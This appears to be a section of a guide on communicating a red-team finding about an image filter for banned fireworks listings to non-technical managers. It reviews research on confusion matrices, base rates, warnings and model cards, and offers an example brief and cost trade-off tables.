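A manager deciding about the fireworks filter may have only ten minutes and may not know what a confidence interval is. The technical record of the packaging finding is better suited to an engineer. Studies of how people read about classifiers give some guidance on what to show the manager, though most of them cover charts and model descriptions rather than red-team findings.

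### The confusion matrix and its alternatives

Engineers often summarise a classifier's results in a confusion matrix, which has four cells for a filter with two labels. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 listings show fireworks, and that the filter catches 91 of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 91 (true positives) | 9 (false negatives) |
| Harmless goods | about 500 (false positives) | about 99,400 (true negatives) |

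"Positive" means that the filter flagged the listing, and "false" means that it was wrong. A firework listing that the filter misses is therefore a "false negative", but most people could not tell from that term that a firework is on sale.

*Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people without technical training can read confusion matrices. The example was an algorithm that labels defendants as at high or low risk of reoffending. In the first stage, all seven interviewees and 98% of the 102 survey participants had trouble with the terms. About half of the survey participants also didn't know in which direction to read the table, and 45% were confused by its layers. For example, some added up all the "positives" when asked only about the true ones.

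The researchers then designed four alternatives. One kept the table but replaced the terms with plain labels such as "labeled high risk" and "re-offended". The other three used the same plain labels in a tree diagram, a bar chart or a flow chart with arrows from the algorithm's prediction to what happened. In an online experiment, 483 people each saw one of the five designs and answered 11 questions, which involved finding a number, comparing numbers or predicting how the algorithm would treat a new defendant.

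| Design | Average correct answers (of 11) | "Easy to understand" (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Table with standard terms | 6.65 | 2.91 |
| Table with plain labels | 8.18 | 5.12 |
| Tree diagram | 8.20 | 5.05 |
| Bar chart | 8.57 | 4.94 |
| Flow chart | 8.91 | 4.76 |

Switching to plain labels made the largest difference and costs nothing. Of the three new layouts, only the flow chart was significantly better overall than the table with plain labels. The bar chart helped only with predictions, and the tree diagram didn't help. People who saw the flow chart answered more questions correctly than those who saw the table but didn't find it easier, so asking readers whether a page is clear is a poor way to choose a layout.

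Even with the flow chart, people got about two of the 11 questions wrong. The participants were paid online workers in the United States, and the study covered only one subject and two labels. A classifier with more labels is harder to present because the number of cells in the matrix grows with the square of the number of labels, so 1,000 labels produce a million cells (Doknic, Möller and Kralj, 2025, *MLMC*). Interactive charts can help with that many labels. In a small test, graduate students without a machine-learning background completed tasks with 86% accuracy, compared with 94% for those who had one (Dilawer and Humayoun, 2023, *MultiCaM-Vis*). But a manager with ten minutes would get more from a sentence naming the one or two mix-ups that matter.

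### Counts and the base-rate trap

A report could truthfully state that the filter catches 91% of fireworks and wrongly flags only 0.5% of harmless listings. Of the roughly 590 listings flagged, only 91 (15%) show fireworks, because harmless listings are so common that even 0.5% of them outnumber the fireworks. Many readers who saw only the first two percentages would conclude that nearly every flagged listing shows fireworks.

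The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of listings that show fireworks. If 1,000 of the 100,000 listings showed fireworks, the same filter would catch 910 and wrongly flag about 495 harmless ones, so 65% of its flags would be correct. A manager who hears only the two percentages can't tell whether moderators will spend most of their time reviewing fireworks or harmless items such as garden hoses.

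Plain labels may not prevent this mistake. In Shen and colleagues' study, they didn't significantly improve answers to the comparison questions, but the flow chart did. Those questions included both the share of non-reoffenders whom the algorithm labelled high-risk and the share of people labelled high-risk who did not reoffend. The flow chart's order also works in words: "Of 100,000 listings, the filter flags about 590. Of those, 91 show fireworks. The filter lets through 9 other listings that show fireworks."

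Overall accuracy is even more misleading. The filter classifies 99.5% of the listings correctly, but a filter that never flagged anything would classify 99.9% correctly. People still often ask for accuracy. *Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors* (Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman, 2019) quotes a developer who said, "Clients only ask for accuracy."

These researchers argue for showing counts because percentages hide how many items of each kind there are. They compared their own bar chart of counts with tables and with ROC curves, which plot the share of targets caught against the false-alarm rate at different thresholds. Non-experts made more mistakes than the other participants, and with tables they were also overconfident in their wrong answers. When participants moved from reading the display to predicting errors in use, they got most questions about classifiers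 with several labels wrong at first. Wrong answers then became rare with the bar chart but stayed common with the other displays.

The study had only 18 participants, and two non-experts saw each display. The displays differed in layout as well as numbers, so the study can't show that counts themselves helped. The main argument for counts is the arithmetic above.

The counts should describe the site, so a manager needs "about 9 of every 100 fireworks listings", not "175 of 870 test pictures". Comparisons are easier when the counts are out of the same total, so "45 of every 100 packaged and 4 of every 100 in plain view" is better than "72 of 160 and 8 of 190".

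### Do warnings improve decisions?

Understanding a weakness is useful only if it helps people make better decisions. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested whether warnings about an AI's weak spots do this. They asked 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw both the answers and the warnings. The AI was simulated, and it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but only three of ten items from two weak groups, such as two similar kinds of woodpecker. The warnings appeared next to those ten items and gave the AI's accuracy on that type of item or how often it confused the two classes.

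| Task | People with AI and warnings, compared with people working alone | Compared with people who had the AI but no warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | Significantly more accurate | No significant difference overall |
| Birds | Significantly more accurate | No significant difference overall, but better on woodpeckers |
| Satellite images | No significant difference | No significant difference |

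In the woodpecker task, people who saw only the AI's answers trusted them and did worse than people without AI. Those who also saw the warning did not, since they could look at the bird again and correct the answer. In the review task, knowing that the AI was often wrong about short reviews didn't help people judge those reviews, probably because they couldn't tell which ones were fake either. In the satellite image task, people working alone were already about 90% accurate, so there was little room for improvement.

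Cabrera and colleagues recommend that warnings be short, cover only common or serious failures, and help people decide both whether to overrule the AI and what to answer instead. A moderator can easily recognise a boxed rocket, so a warning about packaging meets that standard. However, participants in the experiment saw every item, whereas moderators normally see only the listings that the filter flags. Telling moderators that the filter misses packaged fireworks therefore helps only if somebody also sends them unflagged listings to check.

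### What do people need from a longer document?

A model card is a short document that describes a model, its intended use and its performance. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) showed 20 analysts without formal machine-learning training a standard card for a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. Almost half of the analysts could not work out what the model did.

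The researchers then demonstrated an interactive version of the card, with less jargon, a summary at the top, and a box where people could try their own sentences. Eighteen of the 20 found it easier to read and understand. The comparison somewhat favours the new card, because everyone had already studied the old one and then saw the new one demonstrated. Four people found that the text, charts and options gave them too much information. One said they would lose patience after 30 to 40 seconds of hunting for what they needed.

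A red team can copy the summary and the plain wording, but only the operator's staff should have access to the box for trying examples. If anyone could run pictures through the fireworks filter, sellers would have unlimited practice at getting past it.

*RiskRAG* (Rao and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest recent evidence on decisions. It describes a program that writes risk reports for AI models from existing model cards and records of real incidents. Each report ranks the risks, links them to particular uses and suggests what to do about them. The researchers asked 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals to choose between two models for a media task. With the new reports, participants in all three groups gave better reasons for their choice and decided more cautiously than with ordinary model cards. However, caution is a mistake when it leads someone to reject a good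 model.

Rao and colleagues examined 450,000 model cards and found that only 14% mentioned risks. Of those, 96% had text identical to that of other cards, and such generic warnings give readers nothing to act on.

No published study seems to have tested whether lay readers make better decisions after reading a red-team report on an image classifier. The advice below is therefore based on related studies, and a team should test it on its own readers.

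### The fireworks finding on one page

A brief on the packaging finding for the marketplace's management might look like this. The example is invented, including the share of party goods among the listings.

> The filter that checks listing photographs for banned fireworks often misses a firework when a box or wrapper hides part of it. In tests with computer-generated pictures, it missed 45 of every 100 packaged fireworks and 4 of every 100 in plain view. On the site, it probably misses about 9 of every 100 fireworks listings, and about 4 of those 9 show packaged fireworks. Buyers could be injured, and the sellers may be ordinary shops that photograph their stock in its box. We recommend that moderators check every party-goods listing that the filter lets through, about 300 in every 100,000 listings. The head of marketplace safety will decide on these extra checks by Friday. Nobody has tried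 real photographs yet, so we also recommend photographing 30 boxed fireworks and 30 boxed toys this week and running the photographs through the filter. If it catches at least 28 of the 30 boxed fireworks, the extra checks should stop. If it catches fewer, they should continue and a repair should be planned. If it flags many of the boxed toys, a repair could cause too many false alarms. The head of engineering will decide on a repair once the photographs are in.

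The brief contains no technical terms, and its title is the finding. It leaves out the confidence interval for packaged fireworks because the advice would be the same at either end of the interval. The cut-off of 28 gives management a rule before anyone knows the result. If the filter caught 28 of 30 photographs, the 95% interval for its miss rate would be about 2% to 21%, well below the 45% miss rate on the generated pictures.

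It would help to show a picture of a firework that the classifier missed, with a caption explaining what to look at. In the survey on hidden triggers, people often couldn't name the trigger from images alone.

### Matching findings to actions

The right action depends on why the filter fails and on whether staff can find the affected listings some other way. The table shows how much work each option takes for the fireworks filter per 100,000 listings, 100 of which show fireworks. It assumes that a moderator needs 20 seconds per listing, that lowering the threshold doubles the false-alarm rate to 1%, and that three of the missed fireworks are among the party goods.

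| Action | When it fits | Cost in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | Most missed pictures score just below it | About 500 more harmless listings flagged to catch perhaps 3 more fireworks, or 2.8 hours of checking |
| Add human review | Staff can pick out the risky listings without the filter | 300 listings checked to find 3 fireworks, or 1.7 hours |
| Restrict use | The harm is serious and nothing else would work in time | Pausing party goods blocks about 300 listings, nearly all of them harmless |
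| Retrain | The failure also occurs on real photographs, and the team can get suitable training pictures | New pictures and engineering time, then perhaps 100 more harmless listings flagged to catch about 3 more fireworks |
| Retest | The evidence is too thin to justify an expensive action | About a day of photography, while the misses continue |

Whether retraining is worthwhile also depends on how common fireworks are. When they made up one listing in 100, retraining required about three extra checks for each additional firework caught. With one listing in 1,000, it requires about 31. A manager at a site with few fireworks could reasonably reject retraining that a site with more of them should do at once.

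Retraining can damage parts of the model that worked before. Cabrera and colleagues cite interviews with practitioners who fixed one problem and then saw the model start to fail in unrelated ways. Others avoided updates for fear of this. The brief therefore recommends human review first, because it is easy to start and stop and protects some buyers while the team takes its photographs.

### Who sets the trade-off?

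A red team can estimate that a lower threshold would catch three more fireworks listings and flag 500 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the operator weighs a prevented sale against a moderator's time. Beauxis-Aussalet and colleagues argue that the people who use a classifier should take part in such decisions because they understand the consequences of its errors better than its developers do.

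Most managers would struggle to answer if someone asked how many needless checks one caught firework is worth. Hiranandani (2021), in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, notes that people are often inaccurate when they have to state such preferences directly, and proposes asking them to compare two classifiers instead. For the fireworks filter, the team could offer these settings:

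| Setting | Fireworks missed | Harmless listings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 500 |
| B | 6 | 1,000 |
| C | 5 | 1,500 |

Suppose the manager considers one missed firework as bad as *c* needless checks. The total cost of a setting is then

*c* × fireworks missed + harmless listings flagged

Setting B catches three more fireworks than A but requires 500 more checks, so a manager who prefers B to A must value a caught firework at more than about 167 checks. Setting C catches one more firework than B for another 500 checks, so if the same manager prefers B to C, the value must be below 500. Another comparison can narrow this range. Hiranandani's method chooses the pairs so that the manager has to answer few questions, though he tried it on real users only in a preliminary study.

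The answer also belongs in the record of the decision. If moderators later complain about the number of false alarms, the manager can see what the site gained by accepting them.

### Does simplifying hide the uncertainty?

An engineer might object that the one-page brief makes a tentative result look certain. It doesn't mention the image generator or the 40 pictures the checkers rejected, and the figure "about 9 of every 100" depends on a guess about how many sellers photograph their stock in its packaging. Clear instructions can also make people less careful. Two analysts in Crisan and colleagues' study worried that too much guidance on ethics and safety would give readers a false sense of security.

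One answer is to publish the report in layers. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that presents the same test results in two ways. Readers first see a plain-language summary of what a test measures, its main caveat and its intended use, and can switch to a research view with the settings and missing details. For example, when the research view lists missing settings, the summary reads, "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Policy specialists interviewed for the paper wanted clear takeaways because they have little time for technical details. Interviewees liked the result, but Reuel and colleagues have yet to test its usability systematically.

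*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) proposes labels modelled on food nutrition labels, each linked to the underlying measurements and transcripts. In the fireworks report, each number in the brief could link to the technical record, and the record could link to the prompts and scores in the restricted annex.

Splitting a report into layers doesn't help readers who stop at the first one. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark for AI models, lists among its risks users who don't read the disclaimers or don't understand how it displays the scores. A caveat that could reverse the decision therefore has to be on the first page. For the fireworks filter, that caveat is the lack of real photographs. The uncertainty about the share of packaged listings can go in the record, since the assumed 8% is enough to justify a week of extra checks. If management is about to pay for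 an expensive repair based on that estimate, the uncertainty should move to the first page.

*AILuminate* addresses confusing displays by testing them with the intended users and revising them. A red team can do this in an afternoon with three or four colleagues from outside the technical staff, using the same kinds of question as Shen and colleagues. After the colleagues read the brief, the team can ask them how many of 100 packaged fireworks the filter would miss, whether anyone has tested real photographs, and what they would do if the filter caught 25 of the 30 boxed fireworks. If two of them say they would stop the extra checks, the team should rewrite the relevant paragraph before the manager sees it.
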